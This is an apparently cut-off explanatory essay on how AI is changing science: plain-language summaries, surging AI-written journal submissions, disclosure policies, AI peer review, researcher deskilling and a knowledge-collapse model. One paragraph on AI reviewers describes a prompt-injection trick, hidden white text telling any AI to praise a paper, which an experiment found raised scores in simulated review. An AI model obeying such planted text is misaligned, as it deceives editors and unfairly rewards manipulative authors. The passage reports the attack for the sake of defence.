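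A test with medical abstracts gave a different result. Guo, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?*, recruited 150 people without medical training. Each read AI or human summaries of the abstracts, rated them and answered multiple-choice questions. Readers generally rated both kinds about equally, but they answered more questions correctly after reading the human summaries. The AI summaries scored better on standard readability formulas, which mostly measure word and sentence length, so those formulas are a poor guide to what people learn.

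In a newer study, *ReLay*, Chan, Han and colleagues (2026) gave 50 lay readers expert-written summaries of three medical reviews. For three other reviews, the readers asked a chatbot at least three questions before it wrote each of them a personal summary. Their comprehension scores averaged 9.03 with the expert summaries and 9.83 with the chatbot. With the chatbot, 27 readers scored higher, 13 scored lower and 10 scored the same.

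This is encouraging, but readers had already spent time on the subject in conversation before they saw the personal summary, so the study can't separate the effects of the two. Readers also always saw the expert summaries first, so practice may have helped, and 33 of the 83 people who began the reading tests dropped out before the end. Readers' opinions of a summary didn't indicate how well they had understood it, which fits Messeri and Crockett's warning about illusions of understanding.

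Personalized summaries also contained more doubtful statements. In a separate automated test, Chan and colleagues checked the background explanations that GPT-5.2 added against extracts from medical papers. The extracts supported 64% of the explanations in ordinary summaries and 51% of those in summaries tailored to a reader's profile. An explanation may still be correct if a few extracts don't support it. But these explanations are the part of a summary that lay readers are least able to check, and readers may have asked for them because they did not know the subject.

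Readers may take links to sources as a reason not to check an AI answer. In a large American experiment, *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), Haiwen Li and Sinan Aral found that links and citations made people trust AI answers more, even when the links were wrong or invented. When the answers showed how confident the system was, people trusted them less, whether the stated confidence was high or low. Neither feature made people better at telling good answers from bad.

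A label saying that AI wrote a text may not put readers off. Keenan, Karachiwalla and colleagues (*Man vs. machine*, 2026) showed 366 people in 11 countries a blog post about research on food, written either by a researcher or by GPT-4. They told some readers that the post was by AI, whether or not that was true. Readers rated the AI posts slightly lower, but the difference almost disappeared when those posts were correctly labelled. Both effects were statistically weak, and the readers were mostly highly educated people who already followed such research. The study measured readers' opinions of the posts, not what they learned.

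Human editing could correct a summary's scope before anyone reads it. In the blog experiment, an assistant only checked the AI posts for glaring errors, so the results don't show what a careful edit would add. In June 2025, the Wikimedia Foundation planned a much larger trial, which would have shown AI summaries, marked as unverified, to some Wikipedia readers on mobile phones. It paused the plan after editors protested that the summaries would damage Wikipedia's reputation for reliability. Wikipedia articles already open with a summary written by volunteers, and a reader who thinks it overstates a finding can follow the citations and correct it.

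## Journals facing AI-written submissions

People who follow a Wikipedia citation to a journal article trust the journal to have checked it. Journals do this through peer review, in which editors send a manuscript to other experts, usually unpaid, who criticise it and recommend whether to publish it. Peer review is one of the main ways people challenge scientific claims, but it only works if enough experts have time to read. AI has made manuscripts much faster to write, but reviewers have no more time to read them.

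Submissions in computer science have risen steeply. *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is* (Jessica, 2026), a post on a statistics blog, cites reports that ACL, a computational linguistics conference, received more than 17,000 papers in its latest round of submissions, up from about 10,000 in the previous round. TMLR, a machine-learning journal, used to receive 500 submissions roughly every 60 days and now receives 500 every 19 days. These totals don't show how many of the papers were written with AI help or what happened to them, but the management journal *Organization Science* has published figures on both.

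### Five years at *Organization Science*

In *More Versus Better*, Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026) examined 6,957 first submissions and 10,389 reviews received between January 2021 and February 2026 by a journal where all four authors are editors. They could therefore see the papers it rejected as well as those it published.

Submissions have reportedly risen by 42% since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. This figure compares the 23 months to November 2025 with the 23 months to November 2023, so about half of the earlier period falls after ChatGPT came out. Even so, the increase was about twice the 20% rise during the pandemic. The number of papers with little or no sign of AI writing fell, so papers with AI writing account for all the growth. Some of these would have been submitted anyway, though, because authors who used to write without help now use a chatbot.

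Abstracts also became harder to read, as measured by Flesch Reading Ease, a standard readability formula:

206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

Higher readability scores mean easier text. "Teams that meet often learn faster" scores 88, while "Frequent interaction facilitates accelerated organizational learning," also six words long, scores −124. Between January 2021 and January 2026, the average score fell by 1.28 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a typical abstract in 2026 was harder to read than about nine in ten of the earlier ones. Abstracts with more AI writing had more jargon but less passive voice and hedging.

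### What the detector measures

The editors looked for AI writing with Pangram, a commercial program trained to distinguish human from AI text. They mostly ran it on abstracts and sorted the papers into four groups by score, from 0% to 100%. For texts as short as an abstract, the score combines how much of the text looks AI-written with the program's confidence, so a score of 50% does not mean that AI wrote half. The editors also scored 230 full manuscripts. Papers with high-scoring abstracts usually scored high in the rest of the text too, but individual papers varied widely.

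Pangram's makers say it is right about 99.84% of human texts, which would mean one or two false accusations for every 1,000 honest authors. An independent test that the editors cite found even fewer, and found that the program missed between 0.5% and 3.8% of AI texts. Almost all the abstracts from before ChatGPT scored low, whether or not the authors worked in an English-speaking country. That is reassuring, because some earlier detectors misjudged non-native writers more often. (Pangram's makers gave the editors free credits and technical support.)

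The detector can't show whether AI did anything besides write the text. The editors used AI to write code for their own report, outline sections and find better phrasing, then revised the text heavily by hand. The report scored 8.8%, and Pangram classified it as entirely human. An AI agent could run every analysis in a paper undetected if a person wrote the prose. A researcher who did all the work herself but asked a chatbot to translate her abstract might get a high score.

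### Which papers the editors rejected

An editor can reject a paper at once, which is called a desk rejection, or send it to reviewers. After review, the editor rejects it or invites the authors to revise it. The table covers papers submitted after ChatGPT's release:

| AI score of the abstract | Papers | Desk-rejected | Rejected after review | Invited to revise | No outcome listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
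| Below 15% | 2,754 | 44% | 41% | 12% | 4% |
| 15% to 30% | 771 | 39% | 40% | 13% | 8% |
| 30% to 70% | 717 | 57% | 31% | 6% | 7% |
| Above 70% | 473 | 70% | 18% | 3% | 10% |

Among papers with an outcome, the editors rejected 88% of the lowest-scoring group and 96% of the highest. The rates for all submissions are closer, at 85% and 87%, because more of the recent, AI-heavy papers have no outcome yet. Those papers are presumably still under review. Gartenberg and colleagues write that papers scoring above 30% had desk-rejection rates nearly 30 percentage points higher than the rest. By their counts, the rates were 62% and 43%, a gap of 19 points. Only the group above 70% comes close to the gap they describe.

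The editors who made these decisions probably did not know which papers AI had helped to write, so their judgements are some evidence that the AI-heavy papers were weaker. It is less clear that AI made them weaker, because the link between AI writing and rejection disappeared when Gartenberg and colleagues compared papers by the same author. Authors who rely heavily on AI may write weaker papers anyway, or may turn to it when they are struggling with a paper. The editors point out that the journal has to read the papers either way.

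A journal could save time by automatically rejecting every paper that scores above 30%. At *Organization Science*, this would have spared reviewers 454 of the 2,475 papers they received, or 18%. It would also have rejected 55 of the 485 papers that editors invited authors to revise, or 11%. Gartenberg and colleagues oppose such a rule because authors would learn to get around it. They would use the score only to decide which papers to check more closely before sending them to reviewers.

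### Why rejection does not deter authors

An author who can write quickly can make up for a high rejection rate by submitting more papers. If someone submits 20 AI-heavy papers to journals like this one, and each has an independent 3.2% chance of an invitation to revise, the chance of at least one invitation is 1 − 0.968²⁰, or about 48%, compared with 12% for a single paper with little AI writing. Editors would send about six of the 20 papers to reviewers.

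Overworked reviewers make more mistakes, so weak papers are more likely to be accepted, which encourages authors to submit more of them. In a post, Jessica calls this the "review death spiral". Many business schools also encourage submissions by counting publications in a fixed list of journals when they decide on promotions.

Gartenberg and colleagues looked for this effect using a list that the University of Texas at Dallas introduced in 2005. They matched 48 schools that had responded strongly to the list with 48 that had not. After ChatGPT's release, monthly submissions per school grew by about 0.1 papers more in the first group than in the second, or just over one extra paper a year. All the extra papers showed signs of AI writing. Without schools in mainland China and Hong Kong, the difference was smaller, and for the papers with the most AI writing it could have been due to chance.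 The editors call their measure of incentives noisy, but the result casts doubt on whether journals can solve the problem while universities keep counting papers.

### More papers and less informative prose

*Organization Science* is one journal in one field. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before peer review) from January 2018 to June 2024. They had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and used the differences in wording to detect AI use in later ones. They then compared each author's output before and after the first sign of AI use with that of similar authors who showed none.

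Output rose by 36% on arXiv (physics, mathematics and computing), 53% on bioRxiv (biology) and 60% on SSRN (social sciences). It rose most among authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, by 43% to 89% depending on the archive, compared with 24% to 46% among authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. One would expect this if AI mainly removes the burden of writing in a second language.

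Part of the increase in output may not be due to AI. An author entering a productive spell posts more papers, so has more chances to be flagged as an AI user. More output also does not guarantee more acceptances. At *Organization Science*, teams based entirely outside English-speaking countries had a much higher desk-rejection rate, and using AI did not narrow the gap.

Kusumegi and colleagues also tested whether reviewers can still use good prose as a sign of good research. Among papers without signs of AI use, more complex prose went with a higher chance of having appeared in a journal or conference by June 2024, but among AI-assisted papers it went with a lower chance. They found the same reversal in the scores reviewers gave 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference.

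Publication is an imperfect measure of quality, especially for preprints only a few months old, though the result held when the researchers accounted for field and month. The result also complicates the findings at *Organization Science*, where the editors treat complex prose as bad writing. Before AI, complex prose was often a good sign, perhaps because only people who knew a subject well could write about it that way. Now that anyone can produce such prose, Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors will rely more on an author's reputation or university, which would hurt the newcomers whom AI was helping to write.

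### Bigger careers and narrower topics

A researcher may gain from AI even if her field does not. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (*Nature*, 2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. They used a language model to identify, from titles and abstracts, 310,957 papers that used AI as a research method. The study did not examine whether AI wrote the text of these papers, and most of the methods it counted are older than chatbots.

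Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it began leading projects 1.37 years sooner. The advantage remained when Hao and colleagues compared people with similar early careers, but ambition or money could still explain some of it.

To measure how broad the research was, Hao and colleagues converted each paper into a list of 768 numbers, with similar numbers for papers on similar topics. They drew batches of papers and measured the distance from the centre of each batch to its furthest paper. This distance was typically 4.63% shorter for AI papers. Papers citing the same AI study were also 22% less likely to cite one another. Hao and colleagues think AI draws scientists towards questions with plenty of data, which supports Messeri and Crockett's warning about an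 illusion of breadth.

A 4.63% difference is small, and it is hard to tell how many neglected questions it represents. AI may also broaden what scientists read. Kusumegi and colleagues found that researchers who started writing with AI cited more books, as well as newer and less famous papers. Scientists could be reading more widely and still choosing from a narrower range of problems.

### Rules that rely on disclosure

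Most journals have responded by asking authors to say when they use AI. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) covers the policies of 5,114 leading journals. Of these, 3,556 required disclosure in January 2025, while 27 banned AI and two allowed it without disclosure. The rest had no policy that He and Bu could find. By October, nearly 800 more required disclosure.

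The two researchers estimated the amount of AI writing in 5.2 million abstracts from January 2021 to June 2025. AI writing grew just as fast in journals with an AI policy as in those without one. They also searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found only 76 that disclosed AI help with writing, about one in 1,000. The disclosure rate had reached 0.43% by early 2025, when the estimated share of AI writing was about 40 times as high.

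About two thirds of the 76 papers appeared in journals with a policy, and about 70% of the journals had one, so authors seem to have been no more likely to disclose when a journal had a policy. The true disclosure rate may be somewhat higher, because He and Bu checked only the methods and acknowledgements, and a few journals ask for disclosure in a cover letter. Some policies were also too new to have affected the papers. But these problems would have to be very large to explain a ratio of 40 to one.

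He and Bu suggest that many authors do not disclose AI use because they do not know how much they have to report, or fear that reviewers will think less of them. According to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Why Authors Aren't Disclosing AI Use* (2026), many see AI help as similar to plagiarism and try to hide it. The article's author owns an editing company and reports a surge in requests to remove the signs of AI from manuscripts. A critic quoted in The Scientist's *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use* calls failure to disclose "a lie". He wants publishers to stop exempting "light editing", because nobody knows what its limits are.

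Clearer rules would help authors who want to comply. In December PLOS Medicine (2026) published an editorial explaining its publisher's updated policy on AI use and disclosure. The European Commission's guidelines and the Leiden Declaration also call for researchers to report the tools they have used. All of these depend on authors volunteering information that could count against them, so an honest author may fare worse than one who says nothing. Even full disclosure would not reduce the number of papers reviewers have to read.

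### Limits, fees and penalties

A journal or conference could cap how many papers each author submits. The cap would be easy to understand and would not require anyone to detect AI. But authors could get around it by putting different colleagues' names on their papers. A low cap would stop the head of a large laboratory from submitting good work with each of her students.

Gartenberg and colleagues suggest that journals consider fees that rise with the number of papers an author has under review at once. If the first paper were free, the second cost $100 and each further one cost twice as much as the last, an author with ten papers would pay $51,100 in total. Journals would have to share their submission lists, or authors could avoid the fee by sending each paper to a different journal. Gartenberg and colleagues also worry about the effect on researchers with little money and on those who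 do produce many good papers, so they offer the idea only for discussion.

Penalties can work where an institution has something to withhold. *AI's Latest Casualty*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the International Conference on Machine Learning desk-rejected about 500 submissions in March 2026 because a similar number of reviewers had broken its ban on AI. These reviewers were working in return for having their own papers considered. A journal has no such leverage over volunteer reviewers. The conference's penalty may also have hurt co-authors who had done nothing wrong.

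The post argues that peer review breaks down when nobody can trace a judgement to the person who made it. Journals could restore that link by publishing reviewers' names with their reports, and few experts would want to sign a careless, chatbot-written report. But named reviewers might be less frank, particularly junior ones assessing a senior colleague's work.

### AI as a reviewer

More than 30% of recent reviews at *Organization Science* show some sign of AI use. Gartenberg and colleagues compared reviews of the same manuscript, allowing for each reviewer's habits, and found that reviews with more AI writing used more words about theory and fewer about data, and were much harder to read. The AI writing had no measurable effect on which papers the journal rejected, probably because editors discounted those reviews. The shift away from data is worrying because the flaws that Luo and colleagues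 planted in machine-written papers mostly concerned how the data had been chosen, used or reported.

AI reviewers are also open to tricks that would not work on a person. An author can add white text on a white background telling any AI system to praise the paper. Human readers won't see the instruction, but a program that extracts the text will pick it up. *Just Ask the Model* cites an experiment in which hidden text like this raised the scores that language models gave in simulated peer review. Ananya (2026) reported similar concerns in the *Science News* article *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool*. A journal could block white text by giving the model an image of each page, though authors would no doubt look for other methods.

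People who want AI in peer review argue that the present system is already failing. Bruno (2026), in *Could AI Help Fix Peer Review*, calls it broken because there are too few reviewers for the number of manuscripts. He estimates that an average journal receives 30 to 100 manuscripts a day, which looks high, since *Organization Science* received fewer than four a day. But that journal has still had to go from six deputy editors to eleven and from about 30 active senior editors to 60, and some deputies handle more than 250 papers a year. In EDHEC's *Think differently*, a reviewer describes spending time on a largely AI-generated paper that also plagiarised earlier work, but argues that skilful use of AI could be part of the solution.

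*Fighting Fire with Fire*, a paper in *Management Science*, proposes using a trained language model as a first reviewer. According to a plain-language summary of the same title from the UC Davis Graduate School of Management, the paper argues that journals cannot keep AI out, so they should control it themselves. The journal's own system would do mechanical checks, leaving experts to judge whether a submission contributes anything. Editors could at least test this system and see what it did, which they can't do when a reviewer privately pastes a manuscript into a chatbot.

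The main argument against AI reviewers is that peer review does more than find errors. Times Higher Education's *AI is not a peer, so it can't do peer review* describes peer review as one of the few places where scientists still talk to one another. A peer knows the disputes in a field, can see what an author is trying to do and can explain why it doesn't work. An AI system might write the same explanation, but it would not be a colleague who had followed the argument and might build on it. Gartenberg and colleagues fear that the best reviewers will stop reviewing, leaving AI systems to review papers that other AI systems wrote.

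This describes peer review at its best, but many authors will have received a brief, careless report from a human reviewer. The system is also newer than people tend to assume. *Nature* did not require outside review for every article until 1973, and *The Lancet* followed in 1976, so scientists could presumably find other ways to communicate.

The obvious compromise is to divide the work between AI and people. The computer scientist James Zou, in Stanford HAI's *AI's Growing Role as Scientific Peer Reviewer* (2026), finds AI good at spotting gaps but thinks people still have to make the judgement calls. The boundary is not always clear. In the Kosmos example, a reviewer had to know that it was worth asking whether a standard database listed a binding site, even though the check itself sounds mechanical.

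PLOS suggests that journals might need fewer reviewers for each paper if AI handled the technical checks. Using two reviewers instead of three would cut a journal's demand for reviewers by a third. If its submissions had already grown by 42% and it sent the same share to review, it would need about 5% fewer reviews than before the growth. After a second 42% increase, it would need about 34% more reviews than it did originally.

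## Training researchers who can still check the work

Journals recruit reviewers from people who have done research. A doctoral student learns to judge other people's analyses partly by doing her own. She writes the code, gets it wrong and works out why. An AI system can now do much of that work for her, and several experiments have tested whether people who get this help still learn enough to notice mistakes.

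### Learning to program with AI help

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to learn Trio, a library of ready-made Python code for programs that do several things at once. All of them used Python every week, and more than half had programmed for at least seven years, but none had used Trio.

The programmers had 35 minutes to write a timer that prints every passing second while other parts of the program run, and code that retrieves records and handles missing ones. Half of them, chosen at random, could ask a chatbot based on GPT-4o, which could see their code and write the full solution. The others had only the instructions and a web search. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on debugging, reading code and the ideas behind Trio.

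The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, where the researchers did the work. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points than 17. The gap was widest on debugging. The AI group averaged about 23 minutes to finish and the other group about 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But four people without AI ran out of time on the second task, so the averages may understate how much time AI saved.

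Mistakes seem to explain part of the gap in scores. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors and the typical AI user only one. Many of the extra errors came from misunderstanding Trio, so the programmers had to learn how it worked to fix them. Copying out the chatbot's code by hand took longer than pasting it but did not lead to higher scores.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the 26 AI users by how they had worked:

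| How they used AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix their errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
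| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 33%, and the 12 in the last three averaged about 69%, slightly above the group without AI. This suggests that people can use AI and still learn. However, participants chose how they worked, so those who asked for explanations may have been better learners anyway. The 86% figure also comes from only two people.

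Researchers often have to learn an unfamiliar software library, so the task was realistic. But participants took the quiz right after the two tasks, which lasted 35 minutes at most, so it didn't measure what they remembered a month later or whether repeated use of AI would make someone a worse scientist. The participants also had no need to use Trio again. Shen and Tamkin expect newer agents, which require fewer questions from the user, to harm learning more than a chatbot does.

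### Hints, answers and feedback

A chatbot can also be designed to make people do more of the work. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) tested two chatbot designs on nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey. The students had four 90-minute mathematics sessions covering about 15% of the term's curriculum (PsyPost, *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*). One group practised with textbooks and notes, and another with GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. The third used GPT Tutor, which drew on teachers' input and gave hints instead of answers (Knowledge at Wharton, *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*).

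*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review of such trials, reports that GPT Base raised students' scores on practice problems by 48%, but when they later took an exam without it, they scored 17% lower than students who had never had access to AI. GPT Tutor avoided most of this harm, though Bastani and colleagues do not claim that it taught students more than their textbooks did.

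The review also describes a trial in which 968 people practised empathic communication while an AI system assessed and guided them. Their skills improved by about one standard deviation on most measures, roughly enough to move someone from the middle of a group to its top sixth. The participants did the work themselves and the AI commented on it, much as a good supervisor would.

These trials controlled which tool people used but not how they thought, so they can show that one design works better than another without proving that the extra mental effort is the reason. School mathematics problems also have known answers, so a teacher can prepare hints for the usual mistakes. A doctoral student working on a new problem may make a mistake that nobody has made before, and a teacher could not have prepared a hint for it.

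### Endoscopists before and after AI

Experienced people may lose skills too. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Software can now highlight suspicious spots on the screen. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues studied colonoscopies that 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres did without AI, comparing the three months before the software arrived with the three months after. They found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4%), according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning.

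If a decline in the doctors' skill caused the whole drop, they missed adenomas in about six more patients per hundred, with a plausible range of about two to ten. But the patients were not randomly assigned, so the two groups may have differed. For instance, if doctors tended to use the software on higher-risk patients, the remaining patients would have had fewer adenomas to find. The season or some other change at the centres could also have contributed.

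The other experiments tested people who were learning something new, so they could not address this study's question. Its results are more relevant to a biologist who scans microscope images for abnormal cells, which takes a similar kind of attention, than to a mathematician checking a proof, who can stop and think for a week.

### How good advice could erode shared knowledge

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show how a community could lose knowledge even if everyone in it behaved sensibly. The working paper has not been peer reviewed and contains no new data.

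Suppose a programmer has to fix a fault in her company's software. She needs general knowledge about programming and specific knowledge about this system. If she investigates the fault herself, she learns about the system and may also learn something useful to other programmers. When she posts it on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site, it becomes public knowledge. But the benefit to other programmers played no part in her decision to investigate.

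Suppose an AI agent can accurately diagnose a fault in a programmer's software. She reasonably spends less time investigating, and her software works at least as well as before. But she has less to post online, and so do thousands of others with the same agent. General knowledge goes out of date as languages and tools change, and fewer posts replace it. As it shrinks, specific facts become harder to interpret, so investigating becomes less useful and people do even less of it.

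Acemoglu and colleagues measure general knowledge by its precision, *X*, which is higher when the community's picture of the world is more accurate. With the symbols simplified, next period's precision *X*′ follows from:

1/*X*′ = 1/(*X* + *C*) + *D*

*C* is what everyone's effort adds, and *D* is how much the world changes in the meantime. Suppose *X* is 2, *C* is 2 and *D* is 0.25. Then 1/*X*′ is ¼ + ¼, so *X*′ is 2 and general knowledge holds steady. If AI advice halves everyone's effort, *C* falls to 1 and *X*′ to about 1.7. If effort stayed at that level, *X* would eventually settle at about 1.56. But in the model, the loss of general knowledge makes effort less rewarding, so *C* falls again.

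Whether the decline stops depends on the elasticity of effort, which is how strongly people respond when effort becomes less rewarding. The critical value is 4, at which a 10% fall in the reward cuts effort by about a third. Below 4, better AI advice still reduces general knowledge, but the community keeps some of it. Above 4, a community that starts with general knowledge below a tipping point loses all of it in the long run. More accurate AI raises the tipping point, and beyond a certain accuracy every community loses all its general knowledge. The advice is then worthless too, because Acemoglu and colleagues assume that specific knowledge has no value without general knowledge.

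In the model, people are therefore best off in the long run if AI advice is accurate only up to a point. The MIT Stone Center, which published the paper, summarises the recommended policy as a temporary moratorium on agentic AI followed by a permanent cap on its accuracy. A community that still has plenty of general knowledge could skip the moratorium. In medicine, the cap would mean deliberately giving doctors worse advice about their patients. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026), a critique of the model, calls the remedy politically infeasible.

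### What would overturn the result

Another problem raised in the critique is that nobody has measured the elasticity on which the collapse depends. The 25% fall in public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, which the critique cites, fits the first step of the argument, since people who get answers from a chatbot have less reason to post. But the fall doesn't show that programmers know less, or that it will cause further decline.

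In the main version of the model, AI also adds nothing to general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues relax this assumption in an extension, and find that a steady supply of AI-generated knowledge prevents a total collapse. They expect this to work best where software can check the results, as in games and formal proofs. OpenAI's Lean-checked theorems seem to qualify. But in the model, such results count as general knowledge even if no one can explain them, so a community could avoid collapse by this measure while understanding less and less.

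AI might also help people share what they learn, for example by turning a programmer's private fix into a public explanation. If sharing improved fast enough as AI advice became more accurate, the benefit could outweigh the loss of effort.

The assumption that contributing to general knowledge brings no personal reward is the most doubtful one for scientists, because they get jobs and promotions by publishing their contributions. It fits other parts of their work better, such as maintaining shared code, writing up failed experiments and teaching students, which usually bring little credit.

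The model also leaves out teaching. In it, each generation makes its choices and is then replaced by the next. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that real generations overlap, and argues that including this would change the paper's conclusions about stability. Older researchers can pass on what they know and insist that students learn it. But students of the 2020s will be supervising by the 2040s, so this protection lasts only if they learn the skills themselves.

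### Examinations

Acemoglu and colleagues note that professional standards, such as a minimum number of years of medical training, make effort less elastic because everyone has to learn a certain amount. A doctorate could do the same for research. Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues are building AI systems to do research, but their paper *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) lists knowledge collapse among six problems that scientific institutions must address, and calls for new forms of training.

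Banning students from using AI until they are competent would be the simplest rule, but it would be hard to enforce. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of the people told to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, about 25% did so despite a stricter warning. Participants complied only after the researchers moved to a platform that let them record participants' screens. Few universities would want to record doctoral students' screens for years.

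Heidari and Mohseni therefore want doctoral programmes to test what students can do instead of policing how they learned it. Students would defend their methods aloud, analyse data live in their qualifying examinations and criticise work they had not seen before. For example, an examiner could give a student two hours to find one planted error in a short machine-written report and its data. Examiners could use the AI-written claims and projects with known flaws that researchers have already collected in biology and machine learning.

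Heidari and Mohseni also want early-career researchers to do the skill-building parts of research without AI until they are competent. This may be stricter than the evidence requires, since the programmers who asked AI only conceptual questions scored about as well as those who worked without it. But Heidari and Mohseni accept AI as a tutor, so the practical difference may be small. A student could ask a chatbot what a statistical test assumes, then run the test and fix her own errors.

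Universities could build on existing methods. Many already hold oral examinations, and some teachers of introductory programming have tried similar interviews in which students discuss their own code. Shen and Tamkin cite a 2025 study of these code interviews that found positive effects on learning. AI companies have also added study modes to products including ChatGPT and Claude Code, though a student in a hurry can switch to the ordinary version.

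Live examinations take experts' time, which journals also need for peer review. If two examiners each spent four hours on a student, a programme with 30 students a year would need 240 hours. Some good researchers also perform badly under pressure or in a second language. A programme could allow for this by giving students time to prepare and a chance to retake the examination.

Universities could also find out whether the tests and rules work. For one term, they might randomly assign new students to use AI freely, only for explanations, or not at all, then test everyone without AI six months later. By a standard rule of thumb, a trial would need about 30 students in each group to reliably detect an effect as large as the one Shen and Tamkin found, and nearly 120 in each group to detect an effect half that size. Few doctoral programmes admit that many students in a year, so several universities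 would have to run the trial together. They would also need to check that students used AI only as assigned.

### Paying for mentoring

A supervisor who spends an afternoon helping a student find a bug could have had an AI agent fix it in minutes and moved on to the next paper. Heidari and Mohseni want universities to reward time spent teaching students in hiring and promotion. They would judge mentors by their former students' independent papers, later jobs and letters, rather than by the number of papers mentors co-wrote with students, which AI makes easy to inflate.

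These measures are slow and imperfect, because a student's first independent paper may appear years after the decision on the supervisor's promotion, and a famous laboratory attracts students who would have done well anywhere. A university could also measure training more directly by comparing students' results in live examinations when they arrive and two years later, though each supervisor would have too few students for a precise score.

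Funders can pay for mentoring directly. Heidari and Mohseni suggest that funders accept mentoring time as a legitimate research cost and count trainees' development as a result of the grant. They also want applicants to submit an AI-use plan, similar to the data management plans that many funders require. Applicants would explain which phases of the project will use AI and how the team will keep its understanding of the work.

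A plan could easily become a form that applicants ask a chatbot to fill in. Journals have had little success with written declarations. In He and Bu's sample, only about one paper in 1,000 disclosed AI help. A funder would learn more by asking a junior team member, halfway through the grant, to explain one of the analyses. Interviewing a random sample of teams would cost less than interviewing all of them and still give every team a reason to prepare.

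### Skills that scientists have already given up

Scientists no longer do long calculations by hand, and few people think research has suffered. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* cites the long history of similar alarms as a reason to doubt the collapse model. Some of today's skills may be just as unnecessary. Shen and Tamkin left code writing out of their quiz because people can easily correct syntax errors with AI or a web search, and they expect remembering syntax to matter less in future.

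Heidari and Mohseni reply that somebody still understood the methods, the same answer they give about trust in colleagues. They add that earlier tools automated single steps and left a person to judge the result, whereas an AI system can also do the judging.

Students still need to learn to judge results. A researcher who has never done a regression by hand can tell something is wrong when her software predicts a negative weight for a newborn. Subtler errors take practice to notice, and she gets that practice by running analyses and examining the results closely. If she delegates both to AI, she may never learn to spot those errors.

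The endoscopists are a harder case. If the software is always available and finds more adenomas than a doctor working alone, patients may be better off even if doctors' own skills decline. The decline matters when the software fails or misses something a doctor would once have caught. A hospital could guard against this by having doctors work without the software on some days and tracking what they find. A research group could likewise analyse an occasional dataset without AI and compare its answer with the AI's.

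## A proposal to label findings as verified or understood

The examinations and mentoring rules that Heidari and Mohseni recommend are part of a wider framework for using AI in research, which they published in October 2026. Most existing guidance is about honesty and accountability, but theirs starts with what science is for. They also assume that AI is already more accurate, less biased and more efficient than people at the core tasks of research. An argument for human scientists that relied on AI making mistakes would no longer hold once AI stopped making them.

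Heidari and Mohseni argue that one indispensable aim of science is "durable collective human understanding" of the world, in the service of human ends. The understanding is collective because nobody grasps a whole field, so different people understand different parts and can question one another. It is durable only if each generation of researchers learns to explain and challenge the results for itself. They accept that science has other aims, such as prediction and cures, which sometimes compete with this one.

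### When to hand a task to AI

They use this aim to derive a test with two requirements. The first is understanding. After AI has done the task, scientists must still be able to explain, defend and contest the result independently, and must keep the skills to do so. The second is direction. Accountable people must decide which questions matter and what the findings mean for human purposes. Patients, funders and other affected groups set the goals, while researchers choose the hypotheses, methods and interpretations.

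The direction requirement would apply even to an AI system that knew exactly what people wanted. Heidari and Mohseni compare this to an election, where a perfect forecast could not replace the vote because the winner's authority comes from citizens deliberating and voting. They would let AI propose research agendas as long as people set the standards for judging the proposals, give reasons for the ones they adopt, and can reject the rest. They admit that scientists and funders now choose most questions with little public input, and they want to change that too.

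How much researchers can leave to AI depends on the task. Suppose a team wants to know whether night shifts raise nurses' blood pressure. It can let AI search for earlier studies and screen out the irrelevant ones, because in a well-organised literature the understanding comes mainly from putting the studies together. The team must still read the studies its argument depends on. Heidari and Mohseni want papers to list these "core references" separately from works the researchers only skimmed.

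Whether a Lean check is enough depends on who found the proof. A mathematician who has written a proof can safely have Lean check it, since she already understands it. If an AI system found the proof, a successful check does not meet the requirement that people understand it. Mathematicians would still have to identify the key ideas, criticise them, reproduce the argument without the machine and extend it to new problems. Most of OpenAI's October manuscripts had not even been checked in Lean.

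People should continue to interpret the results. If the nurses on night shifts do have higher blood pressure, the cause could be lost sleep, worse meals or the kind of person who accepts night work. A team that simply adopts an AI system's answer may not understand the reasons for it. Someone also has to decide whether the increase is large enough to justify changing the rotas, which is a judgement about values.

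Heidari and Mohseni advise researchers to form their own interpretation before asking AI for others, because people tend to anchor on the first answer they see. Nobody can check whether a researcher did this in private, so Heidari and Mohseni treat it as good practice. They rely instead on whether a named author can defend the conclusion without AI, which colleagues can check.

### The two labels and four rules

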